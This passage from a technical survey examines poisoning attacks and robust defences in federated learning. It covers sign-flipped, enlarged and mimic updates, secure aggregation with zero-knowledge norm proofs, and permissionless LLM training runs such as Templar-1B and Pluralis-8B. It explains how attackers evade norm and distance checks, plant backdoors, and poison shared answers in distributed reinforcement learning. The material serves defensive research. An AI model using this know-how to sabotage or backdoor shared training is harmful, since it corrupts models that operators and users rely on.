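By the averaging formula, if one of four participants multiplies its update by −2, a plain average should still make a quarter of its normal progress, since progress stops only at −3. At that rate, 50 rounds equal about 12 normal rounds, and in one run that the study reports without an attack, the best model appeared in round 12. The error of 73.60 is therefore much too high to be explained by slow learning alone.

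One possible explanation is that the attacker's data were unusual. Suppose that all honest updates share a part g, and that participants 3 and 4 add a further part h because of the fan faults. Without an attack, the average is g + h/2. When participant 3 sends −2(g + h), it becomes

(3g + h − 2g − 2h)/4 = g/4 − h/4

The shared part still moves forward, but the update reverses what the model had learned about fan faults. With six participants, the same calculation gives g/2, with no h term, and the error was indeed much lower, at 36.38. The 2023 benchmark showed a similar pattern, where the same flips lowered the plain average's accuracy by 2 points with IID data but by 78 points with non-IID data.

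This cannot fully explain the result, because the same arithmetic applies to the harder engine data, where the error under attack was only 44.37. The optimiser may also have contributed. The participants trained with Adam, which adjusts each parameter's step according to the usual size of its gradient. Updates therefore stay fairly long even when the remaining gradients are mostly noise, and the attacker doubles its share of that noise. Nobody has tested either idea, but it would be simple to repeat the runs with plain gradient descent or with an attacker from the other group.

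The error of 84.03 looks like a different kind of failure. It was the same for all five seeds, and again with two attackers and with six participants. The model had probably stopped responding to the sensors and was predicting the same value for every engine.

### Mixing updates before combining them

In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) try to make the updates more alike before applying a robust rule. In every round, the server shuffles the updates, divides them into groups of s, and passes only the group averages to Krum or a median. If half the participants send 1 and half send −1, the true average is 0, but Krum must return 1 or −1. After random pairing, about half the pairs average 0, and Krum usually returns 0. Because the groups change every round, no participant's data stay in the minority for long.

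As with the geometric median, grouping divides the expected squared distance between honest inputs by s but can also multiply the malicious share by up to s. Karimireddy and colleagues recommend pairs. The table shows their results on handwritten digits with non-IID data. The first test had no attackers, but some digits were much rarer than others. In the second, 5 of 25 participants used the mimic attack, in which all attackers copy one honest participant.

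| Rule | Rare digits | Rare digits, with pairs | Mimic | Mimic, with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Mimic is difficult for any detector because each malicious update copies one that an honest participant sent. It does harm by making one participant's data count six times, and rules designed to find a typical update make this worse.

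In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues object that random grouping depends too much on chance. With 17 participants and 4 attackers, pairing gives nine groups, and the attackers can corrupt four of them. Their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule to these averages.

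In the earlier example with nine participants, each of the five typical updates becomes (2, 0.6), which is the average of all five together with the unusual honest update and the weaker attacker's update. These five are a majority, so the median is now (2, 0.6) instead of (3, 0). The model makes less progress along the first parameter, but it learns from the unusual participant.

The next results are for handwritten digits, with very uneven data and 4 attackers among 17 participants. Each figure is the best accuracy reached at any point in training. The model reached 98% without attackers.

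| Rule | Flip | Flip, with pairs | Flip, with mixing | Worst of five attacks, with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 51% | 48% | 82% | 70% |
| Geometric median | 58% | 91% | 86% | 75% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 28% | 51% | 85% | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 27% | 51% | 85% | 79% |

Mixing raised the worst result for every rule, but the theory gives it weaker support than these results do. Suppose f of the n participants are malicious and a rule's squared error is at most κ times the average squared deviation of the honest updates. Mixing changes this factor from κ to 8f(κ + 1)/(n − f), which can be smaller than κ only when fewer than one participant in nine is malicious. In this experiment, almost one in four was. Mixing also needs the distance between every pair of updates, as Krum does.

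### A limit for every rule

No rule can remove the problem entirely. An odd update may come from an attacker or from an honest participant with rare and valuable data, and the server may receive the same updates in both cases. Suppose two of ten participants are malicious. Two participants have data that strongly favour w = 100, two have data that strongly favour w = 0, and the other six have data that very slightly favour 0. If the pair at 0 is malicious, the best model for the honest participants is close to 100. If the pair at 100 is malicious, the best model is 0. Whatever value the server picks, it will be off by nearly 50 or more in at least one of these cases.

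Karimireddy and colleagues proved a general form of this argument. If H can be as large as some constant A, the model's final error is at least proportional to bA in the worst case, however long training lasts. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, showed that a constant limit on H is unrealistic even for fitting a straight line, because honest gradients can move apart without bound as the model gets worse. They assume instead that

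H ≤ A + B²G

so that disagreement may grow with the length of g. No rule can then guarantee a useful model unless

f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

When B = 0, the limit on the attackers' share of participants is the familiar one half. It falls to a third if lasting deviations can be as long as g (B = 1), and to 3.7% if they can be five times as long (B = 5). Below the limit, the unavoidable error is at least proportional to fA/(n − (2 + B²)f). With 4 attackers among 20 participants, this lower bound triples as B² rises from 0 to 2, and at B² = 3 the error is unbounded.

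These are worst cases, in which the attackers' updates look like those of honest participants with particularly inconvenient data. A plain sign flip rarely resembles honest updates so closely. The error floor also disappears when A is zero, which happens if one model can fit every honest participant's data perfectly. All honest gradients then shrink to zero during training, so an attacker who keeps sending long updates becomes easier to spot. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training can reach the best model in this case if B² is small enough for the share of attackers. They argue that large neural networks usually have enough parameters for such a fit.

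## Checking updates that the server cannot read

Every check so far requires the server to read each participant's update, which defeats one purpose of federated learning, keeping participants' data private. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) points to attacks that reconstruct private data from the gradients participants send. Secure aggregation prevents this with cryptography that lets the server learn the sum of the updates but no single update. But it also hides the norms and distances the checks need to detect an attacker.

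### How the masks cancel

In the usual method, every pair of participants agrees on a secret random vector, called a mask. One adds the mask to its update, and the other subtracts the mask from its own. Suppose A and B share the mask (50, −20), A and C share (−31, 44), and B and C share (17, 60).

| Participant | Update | Masks | Vector sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3) | + (50, −20) + (−31, 44) | (23, 27) |
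| B | (2, 5) | − (50, −20) + (17, 60) | (−31, 85) |
| C | (3, 4) | − (−31, 44) − (17, 60) | (17, −100) |
| Sum | (9, 12) | (0, 0) | (9, 12) |

The server divides the sum by three and gets the correct average, (3, 4). Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a large number, so a masked entry is equally likely to take any value and the server learns nothing from it.

Suppose C flips its update and enlarges it tenfold, to (−30, −40). With the same masks it sends (−16, −144), which looks no more suspicious than (17, −100). The average becomes (−8, −10.7). The server may notice that the sum is unusually long or that the model has got worse, but it cannot tell who is responsible.

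Participants often lose their connection partway through a round, which leaves masks that don't cancel. The others therefore hold backup information that lets the server work out the leftover masks. Lycklama and colleagues point out that a malicious participant can abuse this step by using inconsistent masks, which can make the server's result arbitrary. A complete defence must therefore check the masks as well as the updates.

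### Proving that an update is short enough

A participant can show that its update is within a norm limit with a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else. The participant first sends a commitment, a value that fixes the update without disclosing it, and then proves that the committed update is within the limit.

*ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) uses the theorem that every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares to prove that an update's Euclidean norm is within a limit. Suppose the limit is 7 and the update is (4, 3). The squared limit is 49 and the squared norm is 25, so the difference is 24, which equals 4² + 2² + 2² + 0². The participant commits to the update's two numbers and these four, and proves that the six squares add up to 49. An attacker with the update (−27, −36) cannot do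 this, because its two squares already add up to 2,025. But the flipped update (−4, −3) passes with the same four extra numbers as the honest one.

The proof must also rule out wrap-around. If the arithmetic wrapped around at 101, then 2,025 would count as 5, and the attacker would pass. RoFL and ACORN therefore make participants prove that no entry is large enough to cause wrap-around.

Both systems can limit the size of each entry instead of the Euclidean norm, but this constrains the whole update less tightly. With a million entries, a limit of B on each one permits a norm of 1,000B.

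### What the proofs cost

In RoFL, each participant commits to every entry of its update separately, and the server verifies the proofs. For 262,000 parameters, proving that an update met a Euclidean norm limit took 157 seconds on a fast machine and 514 seconds on a weak one. The server took about 20 seconds to check each participant's proof. Each participant had to upload 75 MB, 72 times the size of the unprotected update.

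When the limit applies to each entry, the server can spot-check an update instead of checking every entry. Participants commit to their updates before the server chooses which entries to check. Spot checks reduced the time to create a proof from 154 seconds to 9. Lycklama and colleagues assume that a harmful update breaks the limit in at least 0.5% of its entries. If so, checking about 3,700 random entries has a one in 100 million chance of missing the attack, however large the model is. But if the attacker enlarges one entry out of 262,000, the same check misses it almost 99% of the time. Bell and colleagues object to spot checks in another system for this reason.

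*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) has participants verify one another under the server's supervision. Each participant splits its update and its proof into shares and gives one to every other participant. If there are m attackers, they learn nothing from their m shares, but any m + 1 shares are enough to reconstruct the update and proof. The participants test the shares, and the server combines their results using an error-correcting code that tolerates false reports. It then removes the updates that failed and recovers the sum of the rest. The method works only if fewer than about a third of participants are malicious.

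EIFFeL can run any test that compares one update with public values, such as a check of its cosine similarity with the previous round's global update. This check can reject a plain sign flip, which a norm proof cannot, but its reliability depends on the quality of the public reference. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tried four tests against seven attacks, including sign flips, scaled-up updates and added noise. On simple image datasets, accuracy was comparable to that obtained with the same tests on readable updates.

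This flexibility adds a lot of overhead. With 100 participants, 10% of them malicious, and updates of 10,000 numbers, a round took 20.5 seconds and each participant transferred 132 MB. The colour-photograph classifier in that test had 273,000 parameters, so the researchers had to compress its updates by random projection, which lowered accuracy by about 7%. The overhead also grows with the square of the number of participants.

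In ACORN, the server again checks norm proofs, but a whole update needs only a 32-byte commitment. With 500 participants and updates of 262,000 entries, creating a proof and encoding the update took 76 seconds on a laptop and about three times as long on phones. The server verified all 500 proofs in 131 seconds. Bell and colleagues compared how much data each participant must transfer when there are 1,000 participants and each update has about 262,000 entries. Without protection, such an update takes up 0.7 MB. The EIFFeL figure is an extrapolation.

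| System | Who verifies | Data per participant | If a proof fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | Server | More than 51 MB | Round stops |
| EIFFeL | Other participants and server | 240 GB | Server removes the update |
| ACORN-detect | Server | 1.03 MB | Round stops |
| ACORN-robust | Server, with help from other participants | 1.35 MB | Server removes the update |

If a bad proof stops the round, a single attacker can halt training by sending one. ACORN-robust avoids this, but with 1,000 participants it needs more than ten exchanges of messages per sum, and each exchange means waiting for slow phones. *Armadillo* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2025) needs only three exchanges for any number of participants, and it computed the sum up to seven times faster. It works as long as attackers and participants who lose their connection together make up less than a third of all participants.

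*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) describes a proof that enforces rescaling rather than a limit on length. Each participant commits to an update of standard length and proves that it has that length, apart from rounding errors. A plain sign flip still passes, as it does with ordinary rescaling.

Norm proofs stop the same attacks as a norm limit on readable updates, mainly enlarged updates and noise with a very large norm. In Lycklama and colleagues' backdoor tests, norm limits of 4 and 5 stopped a single participant from planting a backdoor in one round by scaling up its update by a factor of 30 or 100. But an attacker who took part in every round could still plant one for rare inputs, such as sevens written in the European style, because few honest updates corrected it. The backdoor reached 50% accuracy after 75 rounds on handwritten digits and after 500 rounds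 on colour photographs.

### Why private distances cost more

A participant can prove the norm of its own update without help, but a distance depends on two participants' updates, and neither may see the other's. The two must compute it jointly, with the updates in encrypted or divided form. With 32 participants there are 496 pairs, so a model with 11 million parameters requires about 5.5 billion private multiplications per round. Coordinate-wise medians do not solve this problem, because they need private comparisons, which require even more work than private multiplications.

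With a single server, the participants have to do much of this work. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues compared EIFFeL with BREA, a single-server system that runs Multi-Krum. With 250 participants and updates of only 1,000 numbers, BREA needed about 190 seconds per round, 18.5 times as long as EIFFeL. BREA also reveals to the server the distance between every pair of updates, which could show which participants have similar data.

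*Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) adapts nearest-neighbour mixing to a single server. Participants compute the distances from shares of one another's gradients, and fewer than a third of the participants can be attackers. The data each participant transfers grow in proportion to dn², where n² is about 1,000 for 32 participants.

Two servers can take over this work. A participant splits each entry into two random-looking numbers, for example 4 into 17 and −13, and gives one to each server. The servers can add and subtract the shares separately, but must exchange messages for every multiplication. Neither server can read an update alone, but if they pool their shares they can read every update. Lycklama and colleagues report, based on discussions with companies, that organisations have struggled to set up servers that participants can trust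 not to collude, even when an outside non-profit runs one of them.

*PRoVeFL* (2026) describes a version of Krum in which servers compute distances on encrypted updates. The servers decrypt only squared differences multiplied by the square of a secret number. This number is the same for every pair, so it doesn't change which update Krum selects.

### Measuring distances in fewer dimensions

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning*, reduce the cost by shortening the updates before comparing them. Their system, ABBR, published in December 2025, works as follows:

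1. Both servers generate the same random matrix of +1s and −1s. It doesn't depend on the updates, so it need not be secret.
2. Each server multiplies its shares by the matrix, which requires only additions and subtractions. With 32 participants, this shrinks an update from 11 million numbers to 2,332.
3. The servers privately compute distances between the short vectors and use a rule such as Multi-Krum to choose which updates to accept.
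4. They shorten some of the accepted updates and add them up at full length.

The table shows the resources that one round of Multi-Krum uses for the 11-million-parameter model, including the preparatory phase. Zhang and colleagues stopped the 64-participant run of the ordinary private version after 30,000 seconds.

| Participants | Time without projection | Time with ABBR | Data without projection | Data with ABBR |
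|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4.1 hours | 2.2 minutes | 16,100 GB | 3.7 GB |
| 128 | Not completed | 15 minutes | Not completed | 86 GB |

The settings are meant to keep squared distances within 10% of their true values. That margin is larger than the 8% by which a flip increases the squared distance at r = 0.04. The typical error is smaller, about √(2/2,332), or 3%, so many flips that were detectable before the projection would remain detectable at r = 0.04. At r = 0.01, however, the error could easily hide the 2% increase.

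To limit the harm from attackers that pass the filter, ABBR finds the median norm of all the updates and shrinks any accepted update above it to the smallest norm received. If the norms are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and all the updates are accepted, the last two shrink to norm 1. This suppresses enlarged updates more strongly than ordinary clipping, but an attacker that sends an update with norm 0.01 can make the server shrink every accepted update above the median to that norm, including honest ones.

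In Zhang and colleagues' tests, ABBR filtered almost as well as the original rules. Without an attack, Multi-Krum's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 78.0% with ABBR and 78.2% without it. The tests covered backdoors, swapped labels, Gaussian noise and two stronger attacks that pushed against the signs of the honest updates. With 20 attackers among 100 participants, those two attacks reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 model to 10% accuracy, while a version of ABBR that groups updates by direction kept it above 81%. The researchers ran these tests without the private computation and did not test a plain sign flip. ABBR assumes that both servers follow the protocol and do not collude, and that fewer than half the participants are malicious.

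### Privacy noise hides attackers

Secure aggregation protects single updates, but their sum can still reveal something about a participant. Differential privacy limits this by clipping updates and adding Gaussian noise, so that the result is almost equally likely with or without any one person's data. In the local form, participants add the noise before sending their updates, which protects them even from the server. Noise with standard deviation σ in each of d parameters lowers the signal-to-noise ratio to

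r = G / (N + dσ²)

Suppose that r = 0.04, the model has a million parameters, and participants clip their updates to a typical norm C, then add noise with a standard deviation of 0.01C to each parameter. The noise vector has a norm of 10C, so r falls to about 0.0004. A flip now increases the expected squared distance by 0.08% instead of 8%, which is less than the 0.14% by which the squared distance typically varies by chance. Strong privacy usually requires far more noise than this.

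The noise also hides enlarged updates. In this example, an honest update has a norm of about 10C after the participant adds noise. An attacker can flip its honest update, enlarge it tenfold and send it without noise. The result has almost the same norm as a noisy honest update, and it lies no farther from honest updates than they are from each other. By the break-even formula, attackers who make up just over 9% of participants can then reverse a plain average.

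Islamov and colleagues compare the error bounds of methods that combine privacy with robustness. One earlier method's bound contains the term b/ε², where b is the attackers' share and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. Halving ε therefore quadruples this term, which represents the combined effect of attackers and privacy noise on the error.

In the central form of differential privacy, a trusted server adds the noise after checking and combining the updates, so the noise doesn't hide attackers. But robust rules may need more noise than averaging does. When updates are clipped to norm C, changing one of n updates moves their average by at most 2C/n. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) proves that the same change can move Krum's output by 2C. If three of five participants send C and two send −C, Krum with f = 1 returns C, but it returns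 −C if one of the three switches to −C. With 100 participants, the server would therefore need noise with 100 times the standard deviation to give Krum the same privacy guarantee as a plain average.

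## The threat in deployed systems

In most of these experiments, the attackers control 10% to 50% of participants, and many take part in every round. How close a real attacker could come to that depends mainly on how many participants a system has and how it admits them.

Chen and colleagues compared attack research with practice in a March 2026 study. They list 14 federated-learning platforms and simulators, nine from industry and five from universities. Only three name a robust aggregation rule as a safeguard. IBM FL names Krum, and Alibaba's FedScope and the academic project Flower name both Krum and Bulyan.

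The list probably understates how widely norm limits are available, because 12 of the 14 platforms offer differential privacy, which normally involves clipping. Clipping restrains attackers only if the server does it. But available safeguards may go unused, and in 2021 Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote that plain averaging was the only aggregation rule in use in real applications.

### How often the server draws attackers

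Chen and colleagues consider a server that draws 10 of 100 participants per round. They calculate that an attacker must control at least 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting four or more into a round.

That figure is correct if the server can draw the same participant twice. Servers normally draw ten different participants, in which case the probability that exactly k of them are malicious is

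C(m, k) × C(100 − m, 10 − k) / C(100, 10)

where m is the number of compromised participants and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding this up for k = 4 to 10 gives 98.9% for m = 68 and 99.1% for m = 69, so 69 are enough.

The correction is small, and the 99% requirement matters much more. An attacker can do harm without getting four participants into nearly every round.

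| Compromised participants out of 100 | Chance that the server draws at least one | Chance that it draws at least four |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 90% | 11% |
| 30 | 98% | 35% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 84% |
| 69 | Over 99.9% | 99.1% |

Krum's condition allows at most three attackers among ten updates. If 20 of the 100 participants are compromised, about 110 rounds in every 1,000 will have more than three. For a plain average, drawing participants at random doesn't reduce the expected harm, because progress falls in proportion to the number of attackers in a round. Over many rounds, the average progress matches what the formula gives for the whole population.

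Chen and colleagues also calculate that an attack lasting five rounds has only a 0.001% chance when the server draws 10% of participants each round. This is the chance that the server draws one particular participant five times in a row. If ten participants are compromised, the chance that five consecutive rounds each include at least one of them is about 13%, and sign flipping doesn't need consecutive rounds.

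### Attackers who don't mind being noticed

Chen and colleagues argue that attackers who want to stay hidden should never enlarge their updates, because doing so significantly lowered the model's normal accuracy in the paper's experiments. Five of the nine industrial platforms on the list don't offer secure aggregation, which earlier papers had assumed would hide the enlarged updates.

This is a good argument against enlarged backdoors, which are useless if the operator discards the model. However, the published measurements cover only backdoors. The team's software also includes sign flipping, added noise and inner product manipulation, but the paper leaves out the results for untargeted attacks because they were incomplete.

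The realistic tests, with 1% to 10% of participants compromised, also did not let attackers enlarge their updates. That may be why model replacement, which depends on enlarged updates, did poorly on shopping and hospital records. Several other backdoors still worked well on images and text.

An attacker who only wants to disrupt training has no reason to avoid visible damage. The harm then depends on whether the operator can undo the damage and identify the attacker. An operator with saved copies of the model can restore one, so a single enormous update may waste only a few rounds. But if secure aggregation hides the sender and clients don't have to prove the norm of their updates, the attacker can repeat the attack.

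A saboteur can also aim for damage too small to notice. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe a model that should reach 85% accuracy but reaches only 78% to 82% under attack. The operator has no reliable benchmark for the task, so may conclude that 82% is the best possible result. The researchers suggest that a competing service might find such a small loss worth causing.

### Why norm limits suit large phone networks

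Google's phone keyboard had about a billion installations when Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote their paper, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of participants. Even 0.01%, their ceiling for attackers who write their own updates, is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at the $25 per device they mention.

The attacker would then have to break into them all, avoid Google's abuse checks and keep the attack code working as the app changed. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that anyone with this access could make money from bank fraud or ransomware instead. An insider at the app's developer might reach a much larger share, but could probably take over the server too.

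They tested attacks at these low shares with plain averaging. In the table, FEMNIST is a dataset of handwritten characters, and Purchase is a dataset of shopping records.

| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of participants | Poisoned updates, 0.01% of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

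Shejwalkar and colleagues call plain averaging highly robust on this evidence. That seems generous, since accuracy fell by nine or ten percentage points on two of the three datasets when one participant in 10,000 was malicious. Their case for simple defences is stronger, because with a norm limit or another robust rule, accuracy fell by less than 1% in most settings even when 1% of participants were malicious.

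A norm limit also did not lower accuracy when there was no attack. On CIFAR-10, with data spread unevenly over 1,000 participants, a norm limit and plain averaging both reached 86.6%, compared with 86.2% for Multi-Krum, 81.1% for Bulyan and 46.9% for Krum.

If 0.01% of participants are malicious and the server draws 50 per round, an attacker appears in about one round in 200. Without clipping, the attacker can send a vector long enough to wreck the model in that round. If the server clips updates to length C, the attacker can move the average by at most C/50, and honest participants then have about 199 rounds to repair the damage. Clipping's weakness against attackers who know g hardly matters here, because 0.01% of participants could reverse training only if a typical honest update were about 10,000 times as long as g.

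This reasoning depends on the size of the population, because an attacker pays for each device, and a given share of a smaller population takes fewer devices. Suppose a service has 10,000 genuine users. At $25 each, 2,000 extra phones would cost $50,000 and make up 17% of participants. With that share, PoisonedFL raised a digit recogniser's error rate to 90% despite clipping. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems can keep out fake participants on this scale. They say a provider that can't should fix the problem before it uses federated learning.

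Later work supports parts of their argument. Chen and colleagues agree that unrealistic settings exaggerate the threat, though their evidence concerns backdoors. *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025) uses case studies of the trimmed mean, FLDetector and another defence to show that the experimental set-up can greatly change how robust a method looks. This is also a reason to be cautious about favourable results, including those for norm limits.

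The claim that stronger defences need too much computation has held up less well. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) presents an aggregation rule that strongly limits how far attackers can shift the result, and its running time grows only slightly faster than the size of its input. In the experiments, the rule neutralised many existing attacks and barely lowered accuracy when there was no attack.

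### Consortia of a few organisations

Banks or hospitals that train a model together are in a very different position because, according to Shejwalkar and colleagues, such groups have 2 to 100 members, all of whom take part in every round. By the break-even formula, a lone attacker in a group of ten equal members can stop training under plain averaging by flipping its update and multiplying it by 9. In a group of two, flipping the update is enough. The aircraft-engine experiment with four participants showed how much damage one member can do.

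Small groups can also use fewer defences. Krum needs at least five participants to tolerate one attacker, and Bulyan needs seven. With two participants, comparing their updates cannot show which one is wrong.

Shejwalkar and colleagues nevertheless consider update poisoning unlikely to be a major risk in consortia, because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. Contracts probably deter deliberate sabotage by members, but they protect less against an outsider who breaks into one member's systems. They don't protect against a programming error that reverses an update's sign, which would have the same effect on the average as a deliberate sign flip.

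A consortium has some advantages because its members are known and take part in every round. The server can track each member's behaviour over time, and someone can call a hospital whose updates look odd.

### Training runs open to anyone

Open training runs let strangers supply a large share of the contributions in each round. Some early runs avoided the risk of bad contributions by not combining participants' work. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025) describes a network on which, in August 2024, participants each trained a complete language model and competed for a winner-takes-all reward, so a bad model lost without affecting the others. IOTA instead has participants cooperate on one model, so a bad contribution can harm everyone's work.

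Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe Templar-1B, a 1.2-billion-parameter language model that anyone could help train in return for cryptocurrency. In each of 20,000 rounds, the system combined updates from the 15 highest-rated participants. A validator, a computer that scores contributions, set the ratings mainly with a loss check:

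1. The validator picks five participants at random.
2. It moves a copy of the model a small step along each one's update.
3. It measures how much the model's error on random training text falls.
4. It ranks the five and updates their long-term ratings.

For a small step of size β along a vector v, the error falls by roughly β(v·g). The check therefore estimates v·g, which norm and distance checks do not measure. A flipped update should make the error rise. Scores for a single round vary a lot, so the system relies on ratings built up over many rounds.

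But the loss check does not measure an update's length. In the published algorithm, the validator reduces the update to the signs of its entries before testing it, so an update enlarged 100 times gets the same score as the original. Templar-1B handles enlargement separately by rescaling every update to the same length before averaging. It then moves each parameter by a fixed amount in the direction of the average's sign.

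A participant could still earn a high rating honestly and then start flipping the sign of its updates. With one flipped update among 15 of equal length, the average would be about 87% of its normal length until the validator lowered the participant's rating.

The system also has a distance check, but it applies to participants' copies of the model. Each participant sends two values from every block of parameters, and the validator compares them with its own. This catches someone who has fallen several rounds behind, but not a saboteur who keeps an accurate copy and sends a reversed update.

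Covenant-72B used the same kind of loss check and rescaled updates relative to their median norm. Lidin and colleagues describe no check on the distances between updates. Such a check would probably detect little here, because each participant sent only 64 of every 4,096 entries to save bandwidth. If two participants chose their entries independently, they would share an average of one per 4,096. Honest participants probably overlap more than that, but their updates may still be close to perpendicular.

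Avraham and colleagues relied much more on controlling who could join. Their model, Pluralis-8B, ran in seven consecutive stages on different machines, and outsiders could join only the middle five. Each newcomer's computer had to show that it was running an unmodified copy of the training software. It then received a signed credential that the organisers could refuse to renew.

Machines working on the same stage averaged 5% of their weights every 20 steps. The published averaging algorithm excludes machines that respond too slowly, but it doesn't test the norm of what they send or its distance from the rest. Each machine clips its own gradients and counts its own training examples, and that count determines its influence on the average. Modified software could skip the clipping or inflate the count, so protection against this depends heavily on the check at admission. The organisers also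 set up alerts for exploding gradients and a diverging loss, which can reveal damage after it has begun.

Splitting a model into stages gives attackers another opening. Each machine passes intermediate results to the next stage, so it can corrupt training even if its own weights look normal. *SENTINEL* (2026) proposes placing trusted verifiers between the stages to check these results. In experiments with more than 75 attack set-ups, its detection F1 scores were consistently above 90%.

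In some newer methods, participants don't share model updates, so norm and distance checks have nothing to measure. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studied reinforcement learning in which participants share written answers to prompts and each trains on everyone's answers. Poisoned answers achieved attack success rates of up to 100% in as few as 50 training steps. Checking the probability the model assigns to each answer, or having another language model judge it, stopped every attack except one that made correct answers needlessly long.

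### Documented incidents

There appears to be no public record of anyone attacking a deployed system with flipped, enlarged or noisy updates. The closest thing to one comes from Templar-1B, where Lidin and colleagues write that rescaling updates to equal length greatly reduced the impact of Byzantine participants in practice. They don't say how many of these participants there were or what updates the participants sent, and some may only have had faulty software.

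The figures from the other two runs are just as hard to interpret. In Covenant-72B, an average of 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and the validator chose an average of 16.9. The rest were not necessarily attackers, because the organisers capped each round at 20 and deliberately kept spare participants, and the validator also rejected poor work and suspected copies.

Pluralis-8B rejected 3.3 million requests to join, nearly all because the run was full or the request was malformed. Fewer than 0.5% failed for other reasons, which included outdated software and closed network ports as well as modified software. The model's error jumped about two thirds of the way through the run because many contributors had left at once.

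The lack of recorded attacks is only weak evidence that attacks on deployed systems don't happen. Operators may not notice a small loss of accuracy, secure aggregation can hide which client sent a malicious update, and companies have little reason to publicise a successful attack.

Criminals have attacked Bittensor, the blockchain network behind Templar-1B and Covenant-72B, to steal money. The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024) reports that thieves emptied users' wallets in July 2024, before either training run, and that the network's foundation traced the theft to a malicious software package. A saboteur could use the same method to control many participants at once, without having to buy or break into each machine separately.
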